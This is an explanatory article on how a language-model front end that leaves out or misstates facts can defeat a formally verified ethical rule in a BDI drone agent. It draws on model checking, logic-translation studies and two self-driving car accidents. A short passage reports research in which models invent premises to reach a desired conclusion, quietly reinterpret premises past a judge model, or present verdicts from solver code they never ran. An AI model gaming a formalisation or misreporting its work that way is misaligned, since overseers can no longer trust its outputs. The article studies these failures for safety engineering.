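# When the language model leaves out the fact that a verified ethical rule needs

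## How a proved rule can go unused

An autonomous agent is a program that decides for itself what to do next, such as which room a robot should search or where a drone should put down a parcel. Many agents have two parts. The first turns raw input (camera images, sensor readings, written messages) into short symbolic facts, such as `obstacle` or `bystander(lawn)`. The second is a small rule-based program that reads those facts and chooses an action. Engineers like this division because the second part is simple enough for them to prove mathematically that it follows its rules, including ethical ones, whatever facts it receives.

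The agents discussed here have two parts, a front end and a symbolic core. The front end is a language model, often with a vision model beside it. The core applies a rule that protects bystanders only if it has received the fact that someone is standing there. If the front end leaves that fact out, the core never uses the rule, and a drone may land on a person even though the proof about the core is correct.

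### Beliefs, goals and plans

The most common design for such a core is the BDI agent, short for beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the information the agent holds about itself and its surroundings, desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The mental terms are a convenience. A BDI agent "believes" something when a formula is in a list in its memory or follows from what is in that list. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defines beliefs as information that may be incomplete or incorrect, and most of the difficulty comes from this.

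The programmer also writes a library of plans in advance. In Gwendolen, the BDI language behind most of the verification work described here, a plan has the form

trigger : guard ← body

The trigger is an event, typically the arrival of a new goal or a new belief. The guard lists conditions, mostly on the agent's beliefs, that must hold before the plan becomes available. The body is a series of steps, which can be actions to pass to the motors or the autopilot, goals to take up, or beliefs to add or delete. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives an example in which the trigger is the goal of eating and the guard is that the agent believes it has money and has no food. In the body, the agent goes to the shop, buys food, goes home, eats, and adds the belief that it has eaten. If the agent has money but `has_money` is not among its beliefs, the plan is unavailable.

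The interpreter runs in a loop. In each cycle, it adds incoming perceptions to the beliefs, picks an intention, finds a plan whose trigger and guard match, and carries out a step. The state of the world can affect which plan the agent selects only through these perceptions.

### What the model checker searches

Model checking searches through all the runs a program could have. The tool tests a stated property in each run, and if a run breaks the property, the tool returns that run as a counterexample. The tool for Gwendolen programs is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), which executes the agent on a modified Java virtual machine that can back up to each branching point and try the other branch. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) points out that AJPF therefore checks the code that the agent will run in operation. The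 check is done beforehand, so it doesn't slow the agent down.

That works for the program, but nobody can search all the ways the world might behave, so Dennis and her co-authors leave the world out. They work out which perceptions the program can receive and have the checker supply these in every combination. Dennis's slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* give a small example of a robot with two rules, one to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if it believes there is one. The robot may or may not perceive each of these, so there are four possible inputs. The checker tries all four and confirms that whenever `obstacle` is among the robot's beliefs, the robot tries to stop.

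Leaving the world out changes the property being proved. A traditional safety proof aims to show □¬bad, where □ means "at every future moment" and ¬ means "not", so nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace this with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes", and describe it as the agent never believing that something bad happens. That description is not quite equivalent to the formula, and the difference matters when facts are missing. The formula requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening, while the description only rules out a belief that something bad is happening, so an agent with no beliefs at all would satisfy it. In practice, AJPF accepts B only in front of a plain atomic fact, and many of the properties the group checks are conditionals, which say that if the agent believes one thing, it believes or intends another. An agent that never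 believes the condition satisfies those too.

There are decent reasons to verify a system's choices against what it believes rather than what actually happens. No model of the real world is precise enough to determine what an action will do. People also judge human pilots in much the same way, by whether they made the safest choice available given the information they had. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee therefore covers the system's decisions but not their effects.

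Their search-and-rescue robot shows what the price can be. It moves over a grid looking for a survivor, and the team proved

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The proved rule is that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it either believes it has found the human or believes the area is empty. The robot's belief that a human is in its square can come only from its sensors, so at each point the checker tries one branch in which the perception arrives and one in which it does not. The rule holds in both branches, but the second includes the case where the robot is on top of a buried survivor whom its sensors have missed. The program then marks the square as empty, and the robot moves on and eventually leaves without violating the rule. Fisher and colleagues explicitly accept this case and do not consider the system incorrect when it misses a survivor.

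To prove anything about actual survivors, Dennis and colleagues add an assumption, correct_sensors, that the robot believes it can see a human if and only if the two are in the same square. With this assumption, a similar one about the motors, and a survivor who stays put, they prove that the robot will eventually find the human on a three-by-three grid. Stating the assumption explicitly is a strength of the method, but the model checker does not show that it is true.

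### An aircraft with four principles

The same approach extends to ethics. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built an agent for an unmanned aircraft and proved that it chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis and Fisher (2024) retell the study in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. The agent's ethical policy ranks four principles from most to least serious: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage self, do not damage property. The agent prefers plans with the fewest and least serious violations.

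The test scenario is an emergency landing with four possible plans:

| Landing option | Principle it violates |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field containing people | Do not harm people |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Empty field | None |

The checker varied which of the four options were available, which gives fifteen non-empty combinations, and the study checked the agent's choice for each one. For example, the aircraft lands on the road only if no empty field is available.

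Dennis lists two other ways the group branched the search. One left the plans anonymous and tried every combination of violated concerns. The other fixed the plans and their consequences and varied whether each plan succeeded. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a forerunner of the 2016 study by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, uses the second method. In its scenario, an intruder aircraft flies head-on at the unmanned one and may appear or disappear at any point. The team proved that if the agent's chosen plan violates some concern, every plan it has not yet tried violates one at least as serious. AJPF took 21 to 25 seconds and 54 model states to check each such property, so the proofs are quick once someone has written the agent.

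In these checks, the agent compares plans whose violations have already been marked. In the earlier work, an external planner labelled each plan with the concerns it put at risk. For the experiments, that planner was a hard-coded stand-in written for the scenarios under study, so the labels were right because the researchers had put them there. If the label is missing from the field containing people, the agent cannot tell that field from the empty one. If the empty field is not an option, the agent will follow the verified ordering at every step and still choose the field with people over the road, because only the road is marked with a violation.

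None of these systems contained a language model, but their developers recognized the dependence on input. Dennis lists "getting the information necessary to start ethical reasoning" among the open questions at the end of her slides.

### The drone, run twice

Some component has to produce the facts that a rule needs. In the satellite controllers that Dennis and colleagues verified, a hand-written "abstraction engine" did this by turning a number, such as a thruster's fuel pressure, into a statement, such as "a thruster is broken". Hand-written translation works well for fuel pressure but badly for street scenes. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) argues that engineers cannot foresee every situation a drone will meet. *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site Selection* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues,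 2026) argues for models that can interpret the scene, using the example of a lawn full of people, which looks flat and landable to a depth sensor. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers on machine learning in BDI-style agents. Of these, 50 use a language model, several of them to turn input from the environment into beliefs, although few so far build vision or language models into the agent's sensing.

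*Human-Inspired Neuro-Symbolic World Modeling and Logic Reasoning* (Qian, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a landing system, NeuroSymLand, that already has nearly the required split. A small image-segmentation network labels regions of the camera image, with "person" among its categories, and symbolic rules then mark a paved area as hazardous if it contains a person. A language model's only role was to help write the rules offline.

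Now put a language model in the front end. A delivery drone arrives at a house with two possible landing spots, the lawn and the driveway. The front end examines the camera picture and writes down facts, once, before the core starts to choose. The core has these two plans, among others, and tries them in order, taking the lawn first:

```
+!deliver : { B candidate(S), B bystander(S) }   ←  -candidate(S)
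+!deliver : { B candidate(S), ~B bystander(S) }  ←  +!land(S)
```

The symbol `+!` marks a newly adopted goal, `-` deletes a belief, `~B` means "does not believe", and S stands for any spot. The first plan is the ethical rule, which removes an occupied spot from the list of candidates. The second plan adopts the goal of landing at a spot where the core has no record of a bystander. The core treats anything it has no record of as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption. Further plans carry out the descent, or send the drone home if no candidate remains.

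The property to prove is

□(B bystander(S) ⇒ ¬I land(S))

The formula means that the drone never intends to land where it believes a bystander is standing. The symbol □ covers every moment of every run, ⇒ means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". B bystander(S) is true when "there is a bystander at S" is among the core's beliefs. I land(S) is true when landing at S is among the core's goals and the core has selected a plan for it, which is how AJPF defines an intention. S is shorthand for a landing site. AJPF's property language has no quantifiers, so the checker tests one formula for the lawn and one for the driveway. The rules of the air that Fisher and colleagues verified for an unmanned aircraft have a similar form. One is that if the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it believes its own direction is to the right.

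When both spots are on the candidate list, each of the two bystander facts can be present or absent, so the checker has four inputs. The property holds for all of them because only the second plan adopts the goal of landing, and its guard excludes any spot with a recorded bystander.

Suppose a woman is kneeling on the lawn, weeding. In the first run the front end writes `candidate(lawn)`, `candidate(driveway)` and `bystander(lawn)`. The first plan matches the lawn and removes it from the candidates. The second plan then matches the driveway, and the drone lands there. Throughout the run, `B bystander(lawn)` is true and `I land(lawn)` is false, so the property holds.

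In the second run the scene is the same, but the front end writes only `candidate(lawn)` and `candidate(driveway)`. Its description may have mentioned the grass, the path and a wheelbarrow but not the woman. The first plan's guard fails for both spots. The second plan matches the lawn, the core adopts the goal of landing there, and the drone descends on the woman. B bystander(lawn) is false throughout the run. An "if … then" statement with a false first half counts as true, so the property still holds, even though I land(lawn) is true.

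The core receives the same input in the second run as it would if the lawn were empty. The checker covered that input, which was one of the four, and landing on the lawn is what the designers want when the lawn is empty. Adding more inputs to the search would not help, because the search already includes every input the core can receive.

### Omissions and false assertions

In this example `bystander(lawn)` is a trigger fact, which is a fact the agent must believe before a given ethical rule applies. Despite the name, a trigger fact may sit in a Gwendolen plan's guard, as it does here, and not in its trigger. An omission occurs when a trigger fact is true but the front end never asserts it, as with the woman on the lawn. A false assertion occurs when the front end asserts something untrue, such as `bystander(driveway)` because of a coat hanging on a fence. That error sends the drone away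 from a good landing spot, and the property holds in that run too.

Models make both kinds of mistake in practice. Hua and colleagues had five multimodal models from early 2026 judge whether candidate sites in aerial images were fit for landing, and compared the verdicts with human annotations. On images of Potsdam, people rejected about 3 percent of the sites that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed and 25 percent of those that GPT-5.4 had passed. GPT-5.4 sometimes overlooked small shrubs and dried branches, which is effectively an omission, and occasionally rated a site lower because of a narrow paved path in the grass, which is closer to a false assertion. The percentages do not measure how often such a model would miss a person, because they cover every reason for rejecting a site and the models gave verdicts, not lists of facts.

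The correct_sensors assumption from the rescue robot separates the two errors neatly. Write present(S) for "someone really is standing at S". The drone's version of the assumption is

□(present(S) ⇔ B bystander(S))

The left-to-right direction of present(S) ⇔ B bystander(S) rules out omissions, because the core believes someone is there whenever someone is. The other direction rules out false assertions, but only the first is needed to protect the woman. If present(S) ⇒ B bystander(S) and B bystander(S) ⇒ ¬I land(S) both hold at every moment, then present(S) ⇒ ¬I land(S) also holds, and the drone never intends to land where someone is standing. AJPF can establish the second implication in seconds. The first is a claim about what a language model writes when it looks at a garden, and no search through the runs of the core can confirm or refute it.

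## Find where the fact was lost

When the drone lands on the woman, the proof doesn't help find the cause, because the core behaved as its designers intended. An investigator has to find the last point in the pipeline where she still appears, which could be the camera picture, the model's description of it, the list of facts or the core's beliefs. The repair depends on which point it is.

This only works if the drone keeps the right records: the images as the model received them, the prompt, the model's complete reply, the parser's result for each fact, the core's beliefs with their arrival times, and the plans it selected, all timed by the same clock. The parser is the small program that reads the model's output and passes the facts to the core. The model's own account of its work is a poor substitute for these records. *Know Your Limits* (2026) studied language models that translate legal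 texts into logic, and found models presenting verdicts as the output of solver code they had never run, when the solver itself gave a different verdict.

It also helps if the front end first describes the picture in words and then turns the description into facts. If it writes the facts directly, the log won't show whether it failed to detect the woman or detected her and left her out.

| Where the drone lost her | What the log shows | Replay that tests it |
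|---|---|---|
| 1. The input never contained her | No image shows the woman | A person looks through every saved image |
| 2. The model did not mention her | She is in an image but not in the description | Run the front end on the same image many times |
| 3. The model described her but wrote no fact | "A woman is kneeling on the grass", then only two `candidate` facts | Run the fact-writing step alone on the saved description |
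| 4. The model had no symbol for her, or chose a neighbouring one | `obstacle(lawn)` | Put `bystander` on the list of permitted facts, with a definition, and run again |
| 5. The fact did not reach the core intact and in time | A parser error, a late arrival, or `bystander(driveway)` | Hand the core the corrected fact at the right moment |
| 6. The guard uses another name | `person(lawn)` among the beliefs | Rename it `bystander(lawn)` and run the core |

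In most of these replays, the investigator puts the missing fact back by hand at one point and runs the rest of the pipeline on the saved data. If the drone now avoids the lawn, everything after that point works, and the loss happened there or earlier. The core is the best place to start because it always gives the same output for the same input.

### From the core back to the camera

Suppose the core's beliefs include `person(lawn)`. The front end noticed the woman and reported her, but the guard checks for `bystander`, and the core treats the two names as unrelated. The place name can also be wrong, as when the front end writes `bystander(front_lawn)` and the candidate is called `lawn`. Model checking doesn't expose these mismatches, because the designers gave the checker the guard's own names to try. Language models easily switch between names for the same thing. *NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki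 and colleagues, 2026) describes how a system that translates one sentence at a time turns "father" in one sentence and "parent" in another into two unrelated relations. To fix this, the engineers generate both the front end's permitted output and the guards from a single list of names. An automatic check can then confirm, before the drone flies, that the front end can write every fact a guard needs.

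If the model wrote the fact but it never became one of the core's beliefs, the parser may have rejected it. For example, the core may expect `bystander(lawn)` while the model writes `bystander(woman, lawn)`, which has one argument too many. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) found that this mismatch was one of two common reasons a theorem prover rejected a language model's formulas. The other was malformed text, such as a missing bracket. A theorem prover stops with an error message, so the researchers notice. If a drone's parser just skips the bad line, the fact is lost without warning. The parser should delay the landing decision and send the error back to the model, much as the researchers did in preliminary tests that allowed up to three retries.

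The fact may also arrive late. Say the core waits two seconds for the front end, chooses the lawn, and receives `bystander(lawn)` a second later. The ethical rule applies only while the core is choosing where to deliver, so it no longer has any effect. This is the only case in the table where the run breaks the proved property, because B bystander(lawn) and I land(lawn) are both true. The designers didn't check this case because they assumed that all the facts arrive before the core starts to choose. They need to make the core wait for a signal that the front end has finished, and add a plan that abandons the descent if a bystander appears during it. Then they should rerun the checker with facts arriving at any moment.

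The model may also attach the fact to the wrong spot and write `bystander(driveway)`. The core then rules out the empty driveway and lands on the lawn, so one wrong word causes both a false assertion and an omission. An investigator can catch this by comparing the woman's position in the image with the outline of each spot. Ordinary code can make the same comparison in flight if the model marks where it sees a person and the code works out which spot that is.

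When the log contains `obstacle(lawn)`, either the engineers gave the model no symbol for a person, or the model had one and chose a related one instead. No guard in the drone's program mentions `obstacle`, so the program never uses the fact. A fuller program might tell the drone to keep two metres away from obstacles, which is fine for a wheelbarrow but not for someone who is about to stand up. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) splits translation from English into logic into two tasks, choosing a vocabulary and then writing formulas in it. Given a vocabulary with a plain-language meaning for each symbol, chat models such as o3-mini translated single sentences well.

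The same test works on the drone. The definition matters as much as the symbol, because a model might reasonably not classify a customer weeding her own lawn as a "bystander". If the fact appears once the list includes "`bystander`: any person at the spot, in any posture, for any reason", the problem was the list, not the model's ability to detect the person. Deciding what else the list should include is harder.

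Sometimes the description has a woman kneeling on the grass and the facts have nothing about her. Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, offer two cheap measures that help here. They had small models first list the predicates (the names of properties and relations) that a problem would need, and then write the formulas. With L for the set of listed predicates and F for the set that appears in the formulas,

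coverage = |L ∩ F| / |F| and usage = |L ∩ F| / |L|

Suppose the drone's front end announces that it will need `candidate` and `bystander`, then writes only the two `candidate` facts. Coverage is 1, but usage is ½ because the model never wrote the `bystander` fact it announced. If it also writes `person(lawn)`, coverage falls to ½ as well, which shows that the model used `person` in place of `bystander`. If the model neither announces nor writes a fact about the woman, neither number reveals the omission. When the description mentions her but the facts don't, the repair is to go through the description and require, for each sentence, either a fact or a reason for having none.

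If she is in the image but not in the description, the investigator can run the front end on that image again and also ask it directly whether anyone is on the lawn. If it answers yes, the model can recognise her and the prompt should have asked. If it answers no, the system needs a sharper image, a better model or a separate person detector. How often models miss such things has to be measured, and a single rerun can't settle even one case, because the output can change from run to run. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 three times on each of 303 logic problems. In one set-up, GPT-5 added invented premises to 88 of the problems, and for 73 of those it did so in some runs but not in others. If the drone's model leaves the woman out one time in twenty, there is about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) that twenty reruns would all include her and the investigator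 would wrongly clear the model. It takes 59 reruns to bring that chance below 5 percent.

Finally, the woman may not be in any image, either because a hedge hid her or because she walked onto the lawn after the drone took the picture. Changing the prompt won't help in that case. The drone needs another camera angle, a heat sensor or a second look before it descends. The investigator should check the image that reached the model as well as the one the camera took. If software shrank the picture and reduced the woman to six grey pixels, the omission looks like the model's mistake even though the image it received had too little detail to recognize her.

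A fact can also get lost in more than one place, so the whole run is worth replaying after each repair. For example, the model may have learned to write `person(lawn)`, but that does not satisfy a guard that requires `bystander(lawn)`.

### Counts from translation into logic

Researchers have counted losses like these in systems where a language model translates English premises into first-order logic and a theorem prover does the reasoning. *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the early systems and sorts its failures into three classes.

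The first is the loss of implicit information. The premises were that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*, but the model left out the fact that Harry is a person, so the prover could not conclude that he gained knowledge. A drone's front end would make the same mistake if it reported that weeding was in progress on the lawn but not that a person was doing it.

The second is explicit information lost through the choice of symbols. The model turned a sentence calling Heinrich Schmidt a Nazi German politician into a single predicate, `NaziGermanPolitician`, so the prover could no longer infer that he was German. The equivalent for the drone would be `womanWeeding(lawn)`, which matches no guard.

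The third class is syntax errors, which affected 38 percent of the formal translations from StarCoderPlus, 24 percent from GPT-3.5 and 13 percent from GPT-4.

The pattern of answers is more informative than the classes. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, LINC with GPT-4 answered "uncertain" 57 percent of the time, against 41 percent when GPT-4 reasoned in plain English. When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was right 93 percent of the time, against 81 percent for GPT-4 reasoning in English. Olausson and colleagues conclude that translation into logic loses information but rarely adds anything false. That may not hold everywhere, since *Know Your Limits* found that translations of legal texts added unsupported assumptions about harm and about which obligations survive. Where it holds, most errors will be omissions. A theorem prover can answer "uncertain" when a fact is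 missing, but the drone's core has no such answer, so when the language model leaves out the woman, the core treats the lawn as empty.

Vishwanadha, Ghosal and Aditya (2025) used the same classes in *LOGICPO* to find out which errors training removes. They fine-tuned small open models on translations that had led the prover to the right answer, then examined the remaining failures on FOLIO by hand, along with those of two older systems.

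| System | Implicit information lost | Explicit information lost | Syntax errors | Other wrong translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-LM, GPT-3.5 | 18 | 20 | 84 | 4 |
| LINC, GPT-3.5 | 22 | 13 | 36 | 1 |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 10 | 15 | 14 | 9 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, fine-tuned | 13 | 20 | 14 | 1 |

Compared with LINC, syntax errors fell by 61 percent and losses of implicit information fell by about half, but losses of explicit information rose slightly. Vishwanadha and colleagues suspect that their models put too much information into each predicate, as in the Schmidt example.

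The filter used to select the training data may also contribute. It kept a translation if the prover's verdict matched the correct one. A translation that has lost a premise tends to produce "uncertain", so it tends to pass on problems where "uncertain" is correct. Those problems make up 33 percent of the original FOLIO training set but 52 percent of the fine-tuning examples that passed the filter, as one would expect if translations with missing premises were getting through.

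The counts are rough. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) audited FOLIO's validation problems, which these comparisons use, and found wrong reference formulas in 42.5 percent of them. LINC and plain-English reasoning both failed on 21 problems, and Olausson and colleagues judged 16 of those ambiguous or faulty. So the difference between 13 and 15 in the table means very little, but flaws in the problems would not easily explain the fall from 84 or 36 syntax errors to 14.

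Since then syntax errors have nearly disappeared, but the formulas have not always become more accurate in meaning. Putra and colleagues make a model build each formula piece by piece. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 99 percent of the sentences from FOLIO came out well formed, but only 40 percent of the final answers were right. With an older method that only restricts the model to a grammar, 81 percent of the sentences were well formed and 61 percent of the answers were right. On simpler problems the piecewise method did far better, with up to 91 percent of answers right. Larger models do well on both form and meaning. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, at least 98 percent of GPT-5's formal proofs compiled when it could choose its own answer, and its "true" and "false" verdicts were right 94 to 98 percent of the time.

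Several analyses from 2026 classify dropped content separately from other errors. Kim and colleagues distinguish omission (a premise that the model never formalised, or a condition that it dropped) from mistranslation, fabrication and contradiction. In the set-up where GPT-5 invented premises, it had to finalise its translation before writing the proof, and comparing the two outputs exposed the additions. Of the 105 additions they classified, 59 restated the desired conclusion as a premise. The comparison could not catch DeepSeek-R1's errors, which were already in the translation. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 openly reinterpreted a design *by* Max as a design that Max *adores* in its reasoning trace, and a second model acting as judge missed it. The comparison would also miss a fact left out of the translation, so an investigator has to go back to the original text or image.

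*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (2026) uses the term "context omission" for cases where the translating model leaves out a condition from earlier in the argument, such as a limit on a variable. In a sample of the model's translations, 83.3 percent were accurate. The omissions waste time but don't make the final result incorrect, because a separate verifier checks it against the program. The drone has no verifier that can check its facts against the garden. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of formal specifications for computer programs, found a missing clause for some special case in 4 of 80 problems. In 10 the conditions were too strict or too loose, and in 21 the task was misread altogether.

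None of these shares applies directly to a camera. A FOLIO problem has only a handful of sentences, and most of them bear on the answer, so losing a fact soon leads to a wrong verdict. Most of the countless facts about a garden can be left out without harm.

### Two road accidents

Investigators have used the logs of two self-driving cars to trace similar losses. In both cars, perception software labelled objects and other software used the labels to decide what to do. Neither car had a language model front end or a formally verified ethical rule.

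On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had Uber play back the sensor data and built a timeline from it.

| Seconds before impact | The software's label | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere |
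| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her for the whole 5.6 seconds, and the car reported no fault. The software gave her related labels but never "pedestrian", which is the `obstacle(lawn)` error. It also discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed, so the information that would have shown her crossing the road repeatedly failed to reach the part that predicted her path. When the software detected the danger, it delayed braking for a second to guard against false alarms. The safety driver had been streaming a television show on her phone, and the car hit the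 woman at 39 miles per hour.

Labeling her a pedestrian might not have been enough. The software gave pedestrians no expected destination unless they were near a crosswalk, and Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the NTSB, the software could still have predicted her path from her movement, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and told the NTSB that the revised version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

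The accident in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, is closer to the drone's, because the car had a suitable response and didn't use it. A human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped within two seconds, and then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet under it. Cruise (2024) released a report it had commissioned from a law firm, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. After going through the car's data frame by frame, Exponent judged that a human driver would probably not have avoided the collision either, but would not have driven on afterwards.

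Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* notes that the woman had dropped out of view of the car's lidar, its laser distance sensor. A side camera still showed her feet and lower legs until the car came to rest, so this was not simply a sensor failure. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Similarly, a front end might receive an image that shows a woman and leave her out of its description.

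Exponent puts the main fault further along. The software had the wrong position for the woman when the car hit her, so it recorded a side collision, which called for pulling over instead of the emergency stop that was needed. The decision-making software had received the fact of the collision with the wrong location, as in `bystander(driveway)`. A map error made things worse. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the map had the edge of that lane wrong.

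The car came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after hitting her. It had still not detected anyone underneath, but one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, and the software treated that as a malfunction.

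## Compare a missing fact with a false one

Once an investigator knows which part of the drone's front end failed to report the woman, the obvious repair is to make that part report people more readily. It will usually then report more people who aren't there, too. How far to go depends on how bad each error is, which depends on how the rules use the fact.

### Which rules each error defeats

The drone's landing rule needs only the no-omission half of the correct_sensors assumption from Dennis and colleagues, which is that the core believes someone is at a spot whenever someone is there. Other rules need the no-false-assertion half, which is that the core believes someone is at a spot only when someone is there.

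Suppose the drone can also hover and lower a parcel on a line, and that it may do this with prescription drugs only when the customer is there to take them. The property to prove is

□(I lower(S) ⇒ B recipient(S))

The designers want to conclude that whenever the drone lowers the drugs at S, the customer is at S. That follows only if B recipient(S) is never true when the customer is not there. If the front end overlooks the customer, the drone takes the drugs back to the pharmacy, but if it mistakes a coat on a fence for the customer, the drone leaves the drugs on an empty porch. The verified property still holds in the second case, just as the landing property held when the drone landed on the woman.

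A rule that prohibits an action when someone is present fails if the language model leaves out that person's presence, while a rule that permits an action when someone is present fails if the model falsely asserts it. The three rules of the air that Fisher and colleagues verified for an unmanned aircraft depend on some facts that must not be left out and others that must not be falsely asserted.

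| Rule | Fact the rule depends on | Error that lets the aircraft break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on | `objectIsApproaching` | Omission |
| Do not taxi without clearance | `taxiClearanceGiven` | False assertion |
| Near an aerodrome, turn left unless told otherwise | `nearAerodrome` | Omission |
| Near an aerodrome, turn left unless told otherwise | `toldOtherwise` | False assertion |

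The aerodrome rule can fail through either error because it has an exception, which works like a permission. Anyone reviewing an agent therefore has to sort the individual facts in its guards rather than whole rules.

The proof that the rescue robot will find a stationary survivor uses both halves of the assumption. If the robot never believes it sees a human, it visits every square, including the survivor's, where the no-omission half guarantees that it would see her. If at some point it does believe it sees a human, the no-false-assertion half guarantees that it is right. Without that second guarantee, the robot could mistake a shop dummy for a survivor and send the rubble-lifting robot to the wrong square. The drone's landing rule doesn't need the no-false-assertion guarantee, so the designers can accept many false reports in exchange for fewer missed people.

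### Twenty landings that look normal

Suppose a fleet assesses 100,000 landing spots, one per delivery, and someone is standing on 1 percent of them. The front end misses 2 percent of the people and reports a bystander on 2 percent of the empty spots.

| | Front end reports a bystander | Front end reports no one |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is there | 980 | 20 |
| No one is there | 1,980 | 97,020 |

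In 20 deliveries, the core never uses the rule that protects bystanders, and the drone lands on someone. In another 1,980, the drone diverts unnecessarily. With these 2,000 errors, the front end is 98 percent accurate. A front end that never reports a person would be 99 percent accurate, but all 1,000 of its errors would be landings on people.

Accuracy is also a misleading measure in more realistic cases. Suppose the engineers adjust the front end so that it reports a false bystander at only 1 percent of the empty spots, but its miss rate rises to 10 percent. Total errors fall from 2,000 to 1,090, but landings on people rise from 20 to 100.

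The fleet's operators may well push for that adjustment, because the errors they see are needless diversions. These make up two in three diversions (1,980 of 2,960), and each leaves a `bystander` fact in the log next to a picture with nobody in it. The 20 omissions leave the same log entries as the 97,020 landings on empty spots. A reviewer picking at random from the landings with no reported bystander would have to check about 4,850 pictures for each omission found. Injuries would reveal some of the 20, but not the ones where the woman jumped out of the way and told nobody. The designers therefore can't get the miss rate from the operating logs and have to measure it on scenes where they already know who is there.

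### More spots to choose from

These figures are for a drone that considers one spot at a time. When it has several, the core looks for one with no recorded bystander, so it may choose a spot because the front end missed the person there. For example, a crowded park might have ten possible landing spots, all occupied, and the front end might miss the person at each spot with a probability of 5 percent, independently of the others. The chance that it reports all ten people is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. In the other 40 percent of cases, at least one spot looks free, and the drone lands when it should have gone home.

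Adding a spot that really is free helps less than one might expect. With nine occupied spots and one free one, and a core that picks at random among those that look free, the drone still lands on someone about 20 percent of the time. (If the front end misses k of the nine people, the core picks the free spot with probability 1/(k + 1). Averaged over k, that comes to (1 − 0.95¹⁰)/(10 × 0.05), or about 0.80.)

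Having more spots to choose from makes omissions much worse but false assertions almost harmless. If all ten spots are free and the front end wrongly reports someone at 5 percent of free spots, the drone goes home only when the front end is wrong about all ten, which happens about once in ten trillion deliveries.

The 40 percent figure assumes that the misses are independent, but low sun might hide everyone in the park at once. If the misses always happened together, the chance of landing on someone in the fully occupied park would stay at 5 percent. If no two happened together, it would be 50 percent. So 40 percent is near the top of the range, but extra occupied spots never make the drone safer. The aircraft with four ethical principles has the same weakness whenever a harmful plan lacks its label.

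### How sure the front end should be

Often the front end will have grounds for suspicion but no certainty, such as a patch of blue behind the roses that could be a sleeve. Let p be the probability that someone is at the spot, c_false the cost of reporting a person who isn't there, and c_miss the cost of failing to report one who is. On average, reporting someone costs (1 − p) × c_false and reporting no one costs p × c_miss. Reporting is cheaper when (1 − p) × c_false < p × c_miss, which rearranges to

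p > c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

For example, the designers might set the cost of a needless diversion at $5 and the cost of landing on a person at $50,000. The threshold is then 5/50,005, so the front end should write `bystander(lawn)` whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds about 1 in 10,000. A front end that reports whatever is more likely than not uses a threshold of one half, which is right only if landing on the woman is no worse than a needless diversion.

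In the table of 100,000 deliveries, the front end reported no one at 97,040 spots, but someone was there at 20 of them, or about 1 in 4,850. That risk is higher than 1 in 10,000, so by the same rule and at the same costs, the drone shouldn't land at these spots without further evidence. Landing without it makes sense only if hitting a person is less than 4,851 times as bad as a needless diversion. At $5 a diversion, that means valuing the harm of hitting a person at less than about $24,000.

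For the prescription drugs, a false fact does more harm than a missing one. If leaving them on an empty porch is 50 times as bad as a wasted trip, the front end should write `recipient(porch)` only when the probability that the recipient is there exceeds 50/51, or about 98 percent. If both rules relied on one fact, `person(porch)`, no single threshold would suit both. The front end would need one symbol for a possible person and another for a confirmed one. Engineers can also rewrite the landing rule to require a positive report that the spot is clear, which makes a false fact the dangerous error there too.

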